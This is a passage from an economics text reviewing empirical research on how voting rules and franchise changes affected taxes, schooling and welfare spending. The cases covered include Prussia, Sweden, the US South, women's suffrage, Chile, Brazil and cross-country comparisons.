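|---|---|---|
| Bringing back fees in public primary schools, 1869 | Against | Defeated |
| Local choice of district officials, 1872 | For | Passed |
| State purchase of railways, 1880 | Against | Passed |
| Tax deduction for income from shares, 1891 | 4% rather than 3.5% | Defeated |
| Canal that would bring in cheaper grain, 1899 | For | Defeated |

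Industrialists wanted small government in some respects but not others. The liberals opposed state railways and wanted lower taxes on income from shares, but they also wanted free schools, funded by local taxes, and a new canal.

Becker and Hornung relied on chance variation in the size of the first class of voters, which depended heavily on how much tax the single richest taxpayer paid. But a major industrialist could also influence a member of parliament without extra votes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of votes from the effect of money.

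The study also compares districts under the same law, so it can't show how parliament would have voted if everyone had had one vote. The Social Democrats won no seats in the Prussian parliament until 1908, although they had sat in the German national parliament, which men elected with equal votes, since 1871.

### Schools in industrial cities

Prussian cities paid for their own elementary schools, and most elected their councils under the three-class rule. In Essen, the Krupp family of steelmakers chose a third of the council by themselves from 1886 to 1894. In Elbing, a shipyard owner was the only first-class voter and chose 20 of the 60 councillors.

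Hollenbach (2019), in *Elite Interests and Public Spending*, argues that factory owners had reason to spend on schools, because they earn more from their machines if workers can read and count. Landowners who need unskilled labour gain little from schooling, and educated workers may leave or ask for higher pay.

In the invented economy, suppose five of the rich own factories and five own land, and a flat 2% tax pays for a school that costs 100. Each rich person pays 5.3. If the school raises each factory owner's profits by 8 and costs each landowner 3 in lost child labour, then after tax each factory owner gains 2.7 and each landowner loses 8.3.

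Among 110 cities with more than 25,000 inhabitants, Hollenbach found that those with a larger share of workers in heavy industry in 1882 spent more on schools per resident in 1905. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share was associated with about 14% more spending and a rise in elementary school enrolment from 63.6% to 65.7% of children aged 5 to 15. Since good schools might have attracted industry, Hollenbach also used each city's distance from coal-bearing rock to predict where industry would develop. The resulting estimates were slightly larger.

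The share of industrial workers is an indirect measure of the owners' power, and workers might have demanded schools themselves. Hollenbach allowed for this by including past protests and the Social Democratic vote, and the result held. Industrial towns may also have had more children, which would raise school spending per resident whoever ran the council, and none of the control variables measures this.

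### An income tax that landowners wanted

Mares and Queralt (2015), in *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation*, found that Western countries with few voters and very unequal landholding adopted the income tax before those with a wider vote. This agrees with Aidt and Jensen's result for Europe. It contradicts the assumption that elites always want low taxes, under which democracies should have adopted the tax first. War doesn't explain the timing either, since *Fiscal capacity in non-democratic states* reports that most income taxes were introduced by non-democratic states in peacetime.

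Mares and Queralt's explanation is conflict between rich groups. Landowners could use an income tax to make industrialists pay for the government. Suppose the factory owners and landowners in the invented economy are considering a police force that costs 100 and is worth 4 to each of them. With a flat tax, each would pay 5.3, so all ten would oppose it. If the tax fell only on factory profits, the five factory owners would pay 20 each, and the landowners would get the police force for nothing.

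Mares and Queralt's *Fiscal innovation in nondemocratic regimes* (2020) applies this idea to the Prussian income taxes of the 1890s. Becker and Hornung describe the pair's earlier study of an 1891 vote on the income tax. Members from districts with more unequal landownership were more likely to support the tax, which fell mainly on industrialists. Large landowners paid little tax on their land, their main source of income.

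This was risky for landowners, because higher tax payments moved industrialists into higher voting classes. But the classes were local, so a factory owner who gained votes in the Ruhr could not outvote a landowner in Pomerania.

The pattern across countries is weaker evidence than the 1891 vote. Regimes with powerful landowners may also have had more capable tax offices, which would have made an income tax easier to introduce whatever the landowners wanted. Peel's income tax of 1842 fits the explanation less well, because it helped pay for lower tariffs on industrial goods.

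### Votes for sale in rural Sweden

Sweden's rule came closer to one dollar, one vote. About 2,400 rural local governments made decisions at town meetings, where in practice only landowners could vote until 1862. Parliament then gave the vote to all local taxpayers, including companies, and a year later made votes proportional to taxable income, without a cap. Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors (2021), in *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education*, note that nobody opposed either decision, because companies were still so few and small that nobody foresaw the effect.

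In 1871 the average local government had 1,540 inhabitants and 156 voters. The 127 landowners had 34 votes each on average, and the 29 other voters had 69 each. Landowners therefore had about two-thirds of the votes, but a new sawmill with 2,400 votes would have ended their majority. In 54 local governments, a single taxpayer had a majority of the votes. By 1900, one industrial company had 87,974 votes.

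Landowners needed cheap labour at harvest time. The law bound farm servants to a master for a year at a time, and the police could fetch those who didn't turn up for work. Children also worked on the farms, so landowners had reason to oppose schools. Industrialists wanted educated workers and competed with landowners for the same people.

The effect of votes is hard to measure because they depended on income. Places where industrialists had many votes were also places where industry was doing well, and they might have spent more on schools anyway. Lindgren and colleagues reasoned that growing incomes should affect spending gradually, whereas control of the meeting changes hands at 50% of the votes.

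Lindgren and colleagues found that school spending hardly varied with the industrialists' share of the votes while landowners had a majority, probably because landowners spent only what the state required. Once the industrialists' share passed 50%, spending rose with it. When they estimated the turning point from the data, it fell between 47% and 52%.

They conclude that spending was 90–120% higher where industrialists and other non-farm voters had all the votes than where landowners had a majority. This looks too high, because their estimates give the effect of raising the non-farm vote share by 100 percentage points, but moving from a bare landowner majority to all non-farm votes raises it by only 50. On that basis, the increase is about 40–50%, which is still large.

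Lindgren and colleagues found the same pattern whether or not a few large landowners dominated. Jens Andersson and Thor Berger, by contrast, found that places run by large landowners spent more on schools. They used data for 1871 only, so unlike Lindgren and colleagues, they couldn't follow the same places as power changed hands.

Industrialists also invested in transport. In related research, real incomes in places with a local railway rose by about 120% over 30 years. The Swedish research institute IFN (2017) reports that places where industrialists gained power built more railways and used less coercion against workers. Surprisingly, it also reports that population grew faster where landowners had more power.

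### Town meetings after equal votes

Sweden's parliament limited each taxpayer to 5,000 votes in 1900 and to 40 in 1909. In December 1918 it abolished weighted voting and gave one vote to almost everyone over 23. It also required local governments with more than 1,500 inhabitants to replace the town meeting with an elected council. Smaller ones could keep the meeting or elect a council.

*Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) uses the threshold of 1,500 inhabitants to compare town meetings with elected councils. A place with 1,490 inhabitants should be much like one with 1,510, except that the law allowed only the smaller one to keep its town meeting. The paper finds that town meetings spent 40–60% less on public welfare than elected councils did.

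Average welfare spending per person was about 10% lower just below the threshold than just above it. But only about 16% of the places just below it held town meetings, since many had already switched to a council. If the places with town meetings account for the whole gap, they must have spent roughly half as much as they would have with a council.

The 2013 version of the article reports that places on either side of the threshold had been similar before 1919, with no sign that they had manipulated their populations, which the church recorded. It also reports similar results from a second comparison based on populations in 1918. However, the estimate applies to places that chose to keep their meetings, and local elites may have fought hardest to keep them where they had most to gain.

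Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom suggest that meetings made it easier for elites to use de facto power. The chairman, often a member of the elite, put each proposal to a voice vote. Anyone could ask for a secret ballot, but farm workers who did so in front of their employer might have revealed that they disagreed. In a sample of 74 places, someone asked for a second vote in only 14% of the required meetings, and 60% of those votes were open. Attendance at these meetings averaged 14%, while turnout in council elections was usually above 50%.

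Low attendance could explain the result without any intimidation. If poor people were less able to spare time for a meeting, the median person in the room would be richer than the median voter and want less welfare. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom reply that some elected councils had the same problem. In about a fifth of council elections only one party stood, and in a few places only one man voted in the first election because the elite had already settled the result. Councils with several parties spent 18% more on welfare per person than those with one. This comparison is less reliable than the one at the threshold, because places with several parties may have differed in other ways.

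The extra money under councils went to relief received at home, mostly by the unemployed and their families. Spending on poorhouses did not rise. People who depended permanently on relief, including those in poorhouses, could not vote until 1945. Membership of unions, temperance societies and free churches was also higher where there was a council, so workers may have found it easier to press for relief.

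Olken's experiment in Indonesia found little difference between meetings and ballots, but the money there came from outside the village. Swedish local governments raised most of their money through a local income tax, so employers who kept relief low also kept their own taxes low.

### When elites spend

Governments controlled by the rich did not always have small budgets. Hollenbach calculates that before 1900, non-democratic governments spent slightly more on average than democratic ones, 8.9% of GDP against 8.0%. Taxes and spending depended more on what the elite owned than on how small it was. Industrialists paid for schools and railways when these raised their profits, and landowners supported an income tax when industrialists would bear most of it.

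Self-interest could also lead elites to pay for public health, since rich people catch infectious diseases too. *Elites and health infrastructure improvements in industrializing regimes* (2023), a study of more than 5,000 Prussian politicians, found that both self-interest and fear of unrest raised spending on health.

Elites had less reason to pay for poor relief, which raises no one's profits and makes it easier for workers to refuse low wages. *Does Democratization Cause Redistribution?* (2021) finds that undemocratic governments, including Sweden's, sometimes introduced welfare reforms to prevent protest. But in the Swedish countryside, unemployment relief was much higher where workers could vote for a council and had a party to vote for.

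## Lost and regained votes in the Americas

In 1867 the United States Congress made the defeated Southern states form new governments that Black men could help elect, and about a million Black men gained the vote. Over the next four decades white Southerners took the vote away, first by violence and then by law. The federal government restored it in 1965. Acemoglu and Robinson use the South as a main example of captured democracy, in which landowners keep control of policy after others gain the vote. Researchers also have a rare chance here to follow one group as it gained, lost and regained the vote.

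### Black officials and county taxes

More than 1,300 Black people held office in the South between 1866 and 1880. They broadly agreed on creating public schools, which the South had largely lacked, and on taxing unused land heavily enough that large owners would sell some of it.

Logan (2018), in *Do Black Politicians Matter?*, estimated how much Black officials changed county taxes. In Downs's model, a politician's race should make no difference, since any candidate who wants to win offers what the median voter wants. But counties that elected Black officials may have wanted higher taxes anyway, so Logan used the number of free Black people in each county in 1860, before slavery ended, to predict how many Black officials it would have. Free Black people made up only 2% of the Southern population and could not vote, but they later supplied a large share of the Black officials. A county with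 1,000 more free Black people in 1860 had about one more Black official.

By this method, each additional Black official raised county taxes by 20 cents per person, a little more than an unskilled worker earned in an hour. The 2020 journal version gives the same figure, but it looks high. Counties with any Black officials had more than four on average, which implies that their taxes were at least 80 cents per person higher than in other counties. The actual gap in 1870 was 60 cents. A simpler comparison that allows for differences in wealth and population gives about 10 cents per official.

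| County taxes per person | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with Black officials | $1.56 | $0.89 |
| Other counties | $0.96 | $0.98 |

By 1877 white politicians had replaced most of the Black officials, and the extra taxes soon disappeared. Logan takes this as evidence that the officials had raised taxes, since a local taste for public spending would have outlasted them. But Black voters were losing influence at the same time, so the reversal doesn't distinguish the officials' effect from that of the people who elected them.

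The taxes seem to have paid for schooling. Among Black men young enough to have attended the new schools, 54.7% could read and write in counties that had had Black officials, compared with 53.2% elsewhere. Older men had been less literate in those counties than elsewhere, so Logan puts the gain at about 3 percentage points. The land policy failed because, although Mississippi seized more than a fifth of its farmland for unpaid taxes, over 95% of that land eventually went back to its original owners.

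### From violence to poll taxes

White opponents of the Reconstruction governments organised taxpayers' conventions, rifle clubs and the Ku Klux Klan. In Mississippi, clubs listed local Black Republicans in "dead books" and refused to employ Black people who voted Republican. In *Whitelashing*, Logan (2023) found that each extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 raised the likelihood of a violent attack on a Black politician by more than 25%. Taxes later fell most in the counties where attacks had taken place.

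We would expect this if an elite invests more in de facto power where it has more to lose. The motive is harder to establish, because many white taxpayers objected to schools mainly when Black children attended them, and Logan notes that resistance to taxes is hard to separate from racism.

Violence alone didn't secure the Democratic Party's control. In 1876, turnout among Black men was still 75% in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina. In the 1880s, the Democrats' rivals won between a third and a half of the vote for governor. Federal prosecutors kept bringing cases over electoral fraud and intimidation. But in 1890 Congress failed to pass a bill to supervise elections more closely, and in 1894 it repealed earlier enforcement laws. Southern states could then restrict voting by law with little fear of federal intervention.

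Southern US states restricted voting mainly through poll taxes and literacy tests. A poll tax was at most $2 a year, about 3% of what a Black worker earned around 1880. Voters often had to pay it six to nine months before the election, and in some states they also owed it for every earlier year. Someone who had missed four payments could owe $10 including the current year's tax, or 15% of a year's income. A literacy test typically required an applicant to read part of a constitution to a white registrar.

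The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that these laws merely formalised the disenfranchisement that violence and fraud had already achieved. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, tested this with data from 1870 to 1920 by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. These counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states passed the laws at different times.

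| Outcome | Effect of each poll tax or literacy test |
|---|---|
| Turnout in presidential elections | 8–12% lower |
| Turnout in elections for governor | 20–22% lower |
| Black teachers per Black child | 10–23% lower |
| White teachers per white child | No reliable change |
| Value of farmland per acre | About 3.5% higher |
| Black population | 3–4% lower |

Turnout showed no sign of falling faster in the affected counties before the laws and dropped as soon as they passed, so Key was wrong that the laws changed nothing. The result is also evidence against the strictest version of captured democracy, in which an elite offsets any change in voting rights by spending more on de facto power. If white landowners had already controlled policy completely, taking the vote from Black people would not have cut spending on their schools.

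Land became more valuable although farm output hardly rose and workers were leaving, which suggests that owners expected lower taxes or cheaper labour. Naidu estimated that the average gain to landowners was about 3.4 times the price rise, or 12%, because bigger farmers gain more from a tax cut than the marginal buyer whose choice sets the price of land. Naidu also calculated that the laws drove away as many Black workers as a pay cut of at least 15% of annual income would have. Poor white people, some of whom also lost the vote, seem to have gained little.

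The estimates for schools are firmer than those for land. When Naidu compared all Southern counties instead of only those along state borders, the effects on turnout and schools were similar, but the rise in land values was half as large and no longer reliable, and the Black population did not fall. Some of the fall near borders may have come from people moving to the next state.

Black workers still had some influence because they could leave. North Carolina's school superintendent warned in 1910 that cutting Black schools further would drive the best workers out of the state. The economist Robert Margo has argued that this threat explains why Southern counties kept providing some schooling for children whose parents couldn't vote.

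### Regaining the vote

Literacy tests lasted because registrars could fail anyone they wanted to. Of the 33 Black people who complained to the US Commission on Civil Rights about voting in Alabama in 1958, 26 had finished high school and six had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in the seven Southern states that still had them and allowed federal officials to register voters directly. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration in those states rose from 34% to 57%. In the four Southern states without tests, it rose from 60% to 71%.

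Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote* (published as a journal article in 2014), studied whether state governments sent more money to Black communities after the Voting Rights Act. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the Act, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between states that had and had not used literacy tests. The third comparison removes the effects of other changes in heavily Black counties throughout the South, such as new federal aid to poor schools, as long as those changes were similar in both groups of states.

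In the states that had used literacy tests, state transfers per person grew by an extra 5% over about fifteen years for each additional ten percentage points in a county's Black population share, or 12.4% for the average county. State money supplied about 37% of local revenue before the Act, so the average gain was worth roughly 5% of a local budget. Most of it went to education, and more Black teenagers stayed in school in the counties that benefited. The results held when Cascio and Washington accounted for school desegregation and Black political organisations.

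White politicians made most of these decisions, since no Southern state had a Black governor during the period and few legislators were Black. George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in his 1963 inaugural address, said in 1971 that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. Politicians who change their position to win new voters fit Downs's model better than the officials of the 1870s do. The study measures how states divided their money between counties, so it can't show whether they taxed the rich more.

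Husted and Kenny (1997), in *The Effect of the Expansion of the Voting Franchise*, studied the size of budgets in 46 US states from 1950 to 1988. They found that removing poll taxes and literacy tests increased turnout, particularly among the poor, so the decisive voter had a lower income. Welfare spending rose sharply as a result, while other spending did not change. This is close to what the tax model predicts.

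The effect of the vote is hard to isolate in this period because Congress created Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, in the same year as the Voting Rights Act. The federal government paid a larger share of Medicaid's cost in poorer states, many of them in the South, so welfare spending there might have risen somewhat even without the new voters. The fall in Black schooling after disenfranchisement is better evidence in this respect, because no comparable federal programme was expanding or shrinking at the time.

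### When women gained the vote

Giving women the vote added voters from both rich and poor families, so economists who found that government grew afterwards needed an explanation other than an increase in poorer voters.

Lott and Kenny (1999) suggest in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* that women had more to gain than men from public insurance. Women earned less on average, and a woman who had given up paid work to raise children could lose most of her income if her marriage ended. Suppose that each man in the invented economy now has a wife who can also vote. Middle-group wives allow for the risk of divorce by voting as if their income were 25 instead of 30, so they want a tax of 50%, while everyone else votes according to household income. Of the 200 voters, 70 want 60%, 55 want 50%, 55 want 40% and 20 want zero. The median voter's preferred rate therefore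 rises from 40% to 50%, although no household has become poorer.

Twenty-nine states gave women the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Lott and Kenny used these differences in timing to study state budgets between 1870 and 1940. Once women could vote, the share of adults who voted rose immediately from 25% to 37%, and reached 43% within a decade. State spending per person had been falling slowly, but rose from $101 to $208 in 1996 dollars in the eleven years after women gained the vote.

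That increase is a simple average, so it includes the effects of everything else that was changing. Thirty-six of the 48 states gave women the vote between 1917 and 1920, just before a decade when states were building roads for the new motor traffic. Lott and Kenny have a better argument against the idea that a general change in attitudes caused both suffrage and spending. The effects of suffrage were very similar in the states that had chosen it and in the twelve that had to accept the amendment without having approved it.

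*Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Grant Miller, 2008) finds that local spending on public health rose by about a third soon after women gained the vote. The money paid for campaigns in which health workers taught hygiene door to door. Child mortality fell by 8–15%. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent declined, so rising incomes or better diets are less likely to have been the cause.

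Outside the Americas, Switzerland gave women the vote in national elections only in 1971. Abrams and Settle (1999) estimate that this raised its social welfare spending by 28%. Together these studies suggest that extending the vote changes budgets when new voters want different things from existing voters, and that income is only one reason why their preferences might differ.

### Landowners and the ballot in Chile

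Before 1958, rural workers in Chile could vote if they could read, but they couldn't easily keep their choice secret. Each party printed its own ballot papers, so a landowner or foreman could hand a worker a particular party's ballot and watch it go into the box. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, tenants who lived and worked on an estate in return for a house, some land and a small wage, and who would lose all three if they lost the job.

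Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, explain how this arrangement gave landowners control of their workers' votes. An employer who can't watch workers all the time pays them a little more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they fear dismissal. If the employer can also see how they vote, he can use the same threat to control their votes.

This kind of control costs the rich little. In the invented economy, a 40% tax is worth 8 to each poor person, but a single vote rarely decides an election. If a vote had a one in a hundred chance of being decisive, voting for the tax would be worth only 0.08 to a poor worker. The worker would vote against it to keep a job that paid 0.1 more than the next best one. The ten rich people need 41 other votes for a majority, which is four or five workers each, and they avoid a loss of 90 each.

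In 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that voters marked in private. Baland and Robinson compared election results across localities before and after the change. Before the reform, the right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, did much better in places with more *inquilinos*. Afterward, this difference disappeared. Naidu reports that land prices fell more after the reform in places with many *inquilinos*, because a buyer no longer got their votes along with the estate.

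The effect on policy is harder to measure. The right-wing candidate, Jorge Alessandri, won the first presidential election after the reform. But the two traditional right-wing parties received only about an eighth of the vote in the 1965 congressional election, and in 1967 Congress passed a law that allowed the government to break up large estates. The secret ballot probably contributed, but so did the rise of the Christian Democrats, who competed for the same voters, and pressure from the United States for land reform after the Cuban revolution.

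### The constitution that Pinochet left

A military coup ended Chilean democracy in 1973. General Augusto Pinochet's government returned much of the expropriated land to private owners and wrote a new constitution in 1980. After Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988, elections resumed under an amended version of that constitution. Voters now had a secret ballot, but the rules limited what a majority could do.

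Chile's electoral law gave each district two seats, and the leading list won both only if it got more than twice as many votes as the second. When two lists competed, one with just over a third of the votes therefore won one of the two seats. The constitution also provided for nine appointed senators. In the 1989 election the centre-left coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but the appointed members gave the right and its allies a majority of 25 to 22. Changes to important laws, including those on education and elections, needed more than a simple majority.

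The new government could therefore raise taxes only with some support from the right. It got that support in 1990, when Congress raised the tax on company profits from 10% to 15% and the sales tax from 16% to 18% to pay for social programmes. Poor households also pay the sales tax, so this was less redistributive than raising the profits tax alone would have been. The right could limit the budget but did not control it, much like the tax cap in the earlier table of limits on the median voter.

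It's hard to say how much higher taxes would have been without these rules, because memories of the coup and a wish to reassure investors also made the centre-left coalition cautious. The appointed seats lasted until a reform in 2005, and Congress replaced the two-seat system only in 2015.

### Electronic voting in Brazil

Brazil has had a secret ballot since 1932, and illiterate people gained the right to vote in 1985. Many of them still cast votes that didn't count. To vote for a state legislator, they had to write the candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. In the early 1990s, about a quarter of adults could not read or write a simple note. Electronic voting machines made voting much easier. Voters typed a number on a keypad like a telephone's, saw the candidate's photograph and pressed a button to confirm.

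In 1998, only Brazilian municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compared places just above and just below that number, using the same method as the Swedish study of town meetings. The share of votes that counted was about 12 percentage points higher in places with machines. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained votes.

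Since every municipality used the machines in the next election, in 2002, Fujiwara could also study state budgets. States where most voters lived in large municipalities gained the new valid votes in 1998, and the other states caught up four years later. Health spending rose in the same order. Moving a whole state from paper to machines raised health care's share of its budget by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by about a third.

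Poor Brazilians rely on public health care, while richer ones often buy private insurance. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven medical visits during pregnancy rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by half a point. Fujiwara found no such change among educated mothers, who mostly had little trouble with the paper ballots. A general improvement in medicine would probably have helped both groups. The study's main weakness is that it compares only 27 states, although the order in which they changed makes a coincidence less likely.

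### Did a new ballot weaken elites?

Chile and Brazil suggest that elites lose influence when poor people can vote privately and have their votes counted. In the United States, the secret ballot, which forty states adopted between 1888 and 1896, had mixed effects. Before then, a voter could cast a coloured card that stood for a party. Lott and Kenny point out that the new ballots made it harder to buy votes, because buyers could no longer check how people voted, but also shut out many citizens who couldn't read. Lott later estimated that turnout fell by 8–12% as a result. It may have fallen because fewer people were selling their votes, which would weaken an elite, or because fewer poor people could vote, which would strengthen one.

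In the South, the second effect seems to have mattered more. In Naidu's comparison of border counties, the secret ballot was associated with a substantial fall in the number of Black teachers per child. Controlling for it also made the estimated effect of poll taxes and literacy tests on Black schools smaller and less certain. The secret ballot had no separate effect on turnout in these counties, so it's unclear how it influenced schools.

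Chilean landowners wanted their workers to vote for right-wing parties, so they had to see the ballots. Southern Democrats expected most Black people to vote against them, and could keep them from registering or voting without knowing how any one person voted. South Carolina had no secret ballot until 1950, but this made little difference to Black people there, since few of them could vote.

The evidence that elites gained by forbidding people to vote is the strongest. In the US South, Black schools lost teachers when Black people lost the vote, and heavily Black counties received more state money when Black people regained it. The evidence that elites gained by monitoring how people voted comes mainly from Chile, where the reform clearly changed how people voted, but nobody has isolated its effect on taxes or spending. In Brazil the effect on spending is clear, but no elite had designed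 the paper ballots to exclude the poor. Fujiwara's results therefore show that politicians respond to votes that count, not that an elite lost control.

Aidt's research on a wider group of countries found that the secret ballot made no difference to tax revenue per person, though it may have increased the size of government relative to GDP. We should expect small average effects like these if secrecy freed some poor voters from their employers' control but kept others who could not read the ballot from voting.

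## Comparisons across countries

Researchers who compare many countries usually test two predictions of the median-voter rule. The first is that governments redistribute more where pre-tax incomes are more unequal. As shown earlier, this follows from the rule only under an extra assumption about the income distribution. The second is that governments redistribute more after a country becomes a democracy. This prediction fails if an elite captures the new government.

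### Does inequality raise redistribution?

Meltzer and Richard (1983), in *Tests of a rational theory of the size of government*, found support for their theory in US history, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* found little support in panel data that follow US states over several years. One country's history is weak evidence, because anything else that changed over those decades could have made government grow. The result for the states held under several methods of estimation, but states may be a poor test of the theory, because the federal government does much of the redistributing and rich residents can move to another state.

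In the 1990s, several economists proposed that inequality slows economic growth because a poorer median voter demands higher taxes, which discourage investment. Perotti (1996), in *Growth, Income Distribution, and Democracy*, tested the steps of this argument separately with data on 67 countries. Perotti measured equality around 1960 by the share of income going to the middle class, the third and fourth fifths of the population. More equal countries grew faster afterwards, but taxes don't seem to explain it. Among democracies, tax rates were higher where the middle class had a smaller share, as the theory predicts, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Of the kinds of spending Perotti examined, only social security and welfare spending was clearly higher in more unequal democracies.

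Perotti also found it hard to separate democracies from rich countries in the data, since only six of the 33 democracies had a GDP per person below $1,500 in 1960. Equality seemed to matter more for growth in democracies than elsewhere, but leaving out Venezuela alone cut the estimated difference by more than a third.

Milanovic (2000), in *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution*, argued that earlier cross-country studies were wrong to use inequality after taxes and transfers, which is partly a result of the policy they were trying to explain. In the 1990s, Sweden and the United States both had Gini coefficients between 0.50 and 0.53 before taxes and transfers. Afterwards the coefficient was about 0.26 in Sweden and 0.42 in the United States. Someone who saw only the later figures would conclude that more equal countries redistribute more. Taxes as a share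 of GDP can also be a misleading measure of redistribution, because a government may tax and pay the same people.

Milanovic used 79 household surveys from 24 countries, nearly all of them democracies. He ranked people by their income before taxes and transfers, then calculated how much the same people's share of total income rose afterwards. The poorest half's share rose by 12 percentage points on average, and by about 0.7 points more where the Gini coefficient before tax was 0.01 higher.

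This supports the prediction that inequality raises redistribution, but not the idea that the median voter is responsible. People in the fifth tenth of the ranking, just below the middle, gained only 0.1 points, whereas the median voter's 40% tax in the invented economy raises the share of ten middle-group people by 1.4 points, from 6% to 7.4%. Middle-income groups did better in more unequal countries, but this pattern almost disappeared when Milanovic treated public pensions as deferred wages instead of redistribution. The surveys cover only cash benefits and direct taxes, so they would miss any gain that middle-income voters get from public schools and hospitals.

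The link between inequality and the gains of the poor may also be partly automatic, as the economist Jo Lind has argued. Suppose two countries both have the 40% tax and equal transfer of the invented economy, whatever their voters want. The policy cuts each country's Gini coefficient by about 35%, which is a cut of 0.10 for a country that starts at 0.30 and 0.16 for one that starts at 0.47. A researcher would find that the more unequal country redistributes more, although inequality influenced neither country's policy.

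### The poor, the median and the rich

Karabarbounis (2010), in *One Dollar, One Vote*, avoided this problem by measuring redistribution as public social spending (pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and similar programmes) as a share of GDP. The study covers 14 rich countries from 1975 to 2001. It measures inequality by the earnings of full-time workers at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, each divided by mean earnings.

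Karabarbounis averaged the data over three-year periods and compared spending in one period with earnings in the period before, to make it less likely that spending had caused the inequality. The estimates also remove lasting differences between countries and changes common to all countries in a given period. They therefore measure whether a country's spending rose or fell, relative to other countries, after its distribution of earnings changed.

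The table gives the percentage change in social spending when each ratio rises by 1%. The standard errors, in brackets, show how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers usually treat an estimate as reliable if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Earnings relative to the mean | All three ratios included | Median only |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | −1.06 (0.23) | |
| Median | −1.44 (0.63) | 0.13 (0.65) |
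| 10th percentile | 1.01 (0.26) | |

With all three ratios included, social spending falls when the median worker earns more relative to the mean, as the Meltzer–Richard model predicts. If the median ratio rises by 10%, roughly the difference between France and the United States in 1978, spending falls by about 3 percentage points of GDP from an average of 21%. The effect disappears when the median ratio is the only one included.

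The three ratios tend to move together. When the median worker falls behind the mean, the poor usually do too, which lowers spending. In the United States between 1977 and 1998, the median fell by about 11% relative to the mean and the 10th percentile by about 19%. According to the table, the first change would raise social spending by about 16% and the second would lower it by about 19%. Someone who looked only at the median would see it fall while spending hardly changed, and would conclude that the median voter's income doesn't matter.

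Karabarbounis interprets the three estimates together as "one dollar, one vote", meaning that when a group gets richer, policy moves towards what that group wants. This is a looser use of the phrase than in the wealth-weighted rules described earlier, which count votes by income. As their incomes rise, the rich and the middle want less redistribution, and they get less. The poor should also want slightly less redistribution when they earn more, yet spending rises. Karabarbounis suggests that this is because they become more politically active. In survey data from rich countries, people on higher incomes were more likely to sign petitions, join parties and take part in politics in other ways, and the effect of extra income was strongest among the poor.

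The result for the poor is hard to explain with probabilistic voting. In that model, parties maximise a weighted sum of people's satisfaction, so they would pay less attention to the poor as the poor became better off, because extra money would then matter less to poor people.

Other explanations would also fit. Many benefits go only to people with low incomes, so if the poor earn more, fewer qualify and more money is left for people with middle incomes. The median voter might then want higher spending without having lost any power. Middle-income voters may also feel closer to the poor when the income gap between them is small. Karabarbounis notes that the country data can't distinguish this idea from the explanation based on political activity.

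The estimates are also less solid than they look in the table. If each country has its own long-run trend in the model, the estimate for the median shrinks to between −0.4 and 0.4 and is no longer reliable. If the model includes the effect of past spending on present spending, the estimate for the median holds, but the one for the rich becomes unreliable or changes sign. Only the result for the poor holds throughout. There are 82 observations, and Austria and Ireland have one each, so the data for those two countries can't show change over time. The earnings data also leave out pensioners, the unemployed and income from capital, which matters most at the top of the income distribution.

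The study also does not explain why Europe redistributes so much more than the United States. In 1980, social spending was already 23.8% of GDP in a group of four European countries and 13.3% in the United States. By 2001 these shares had risen to 26.4% and 14.4%, an increase of 11% in Europe and 8% in the United States. The three ratios can help account for this small difference in growth, but not for the much larger gap in 1980, because the method removes lasting differences between countries.

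### When the rich earn from capital

If government shrinks as the rich get richer, the rich may have gained power, or they may have become harder for the median voter to tax. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, propose the second explanation. In their model, the median voter still decides policy, but the government can tax only wages.

If all the income of the ten rich people in the invented economy came from capital that the government couldn't tax, taxable income would average 23.5 per person instead of 50. The middle group, who earn 30, would be above this average, so they would choose a tax of zero, as the rich would if they controlled policy.

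Luo and colleagues studied 15 rich countries from 1960 to 2007, using the income share of the top 1% as a stand-in for inequality in capital income. When this share was 2.4 percentage points higher, government spending was lower by about 2.6% of GDP. Wage inequality had the opposite effect in some of their estimates, as Meltzer and Richard predicted, but only after they controlled for the top 1% share.

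The top 1% also earn high salaries, fund campaigns and hire lobbyists, so the same figures would also fit a model of elite capture. Luo and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of capital income by predicting the top 1%'s share from internet use and the openness of financial markets. This helps only if neither affects government spending in any other way. That is unlikely for open financial markets, which also make it easier to move money out of reach of the tax office.

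Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) dispute that the rich have been gaining influence. They compare the transfers and services that the middle class receives with the net income of the rich, and find that this ratio has been stable since the 1970s. They also find that inequality at the top plays no role, and that both the poor and the middle class do better under centre-left governments. These results are hard to reconcile with "one dollar, one vote", although Karabarbounis studies how much a government spends, not how much the middle class receives relative to the net income of the rich. Spending could fall behind in a country where the middle class keeps its share, if the poor lose.

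### Does democracy raise redistribution?

The simplest way to test the second prediction is to compare democracies with other countries at one point in time. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin made this comparison in 2004 and found no relationship between democracy and how much governments taxed or spent on social programmes. Decarolis (2017), in *Economic Effects of Democracy*, also found no stable relationship between democracy and taxes or spending from 1978 to 1988, though the middle class had a larger share of income in democracies.

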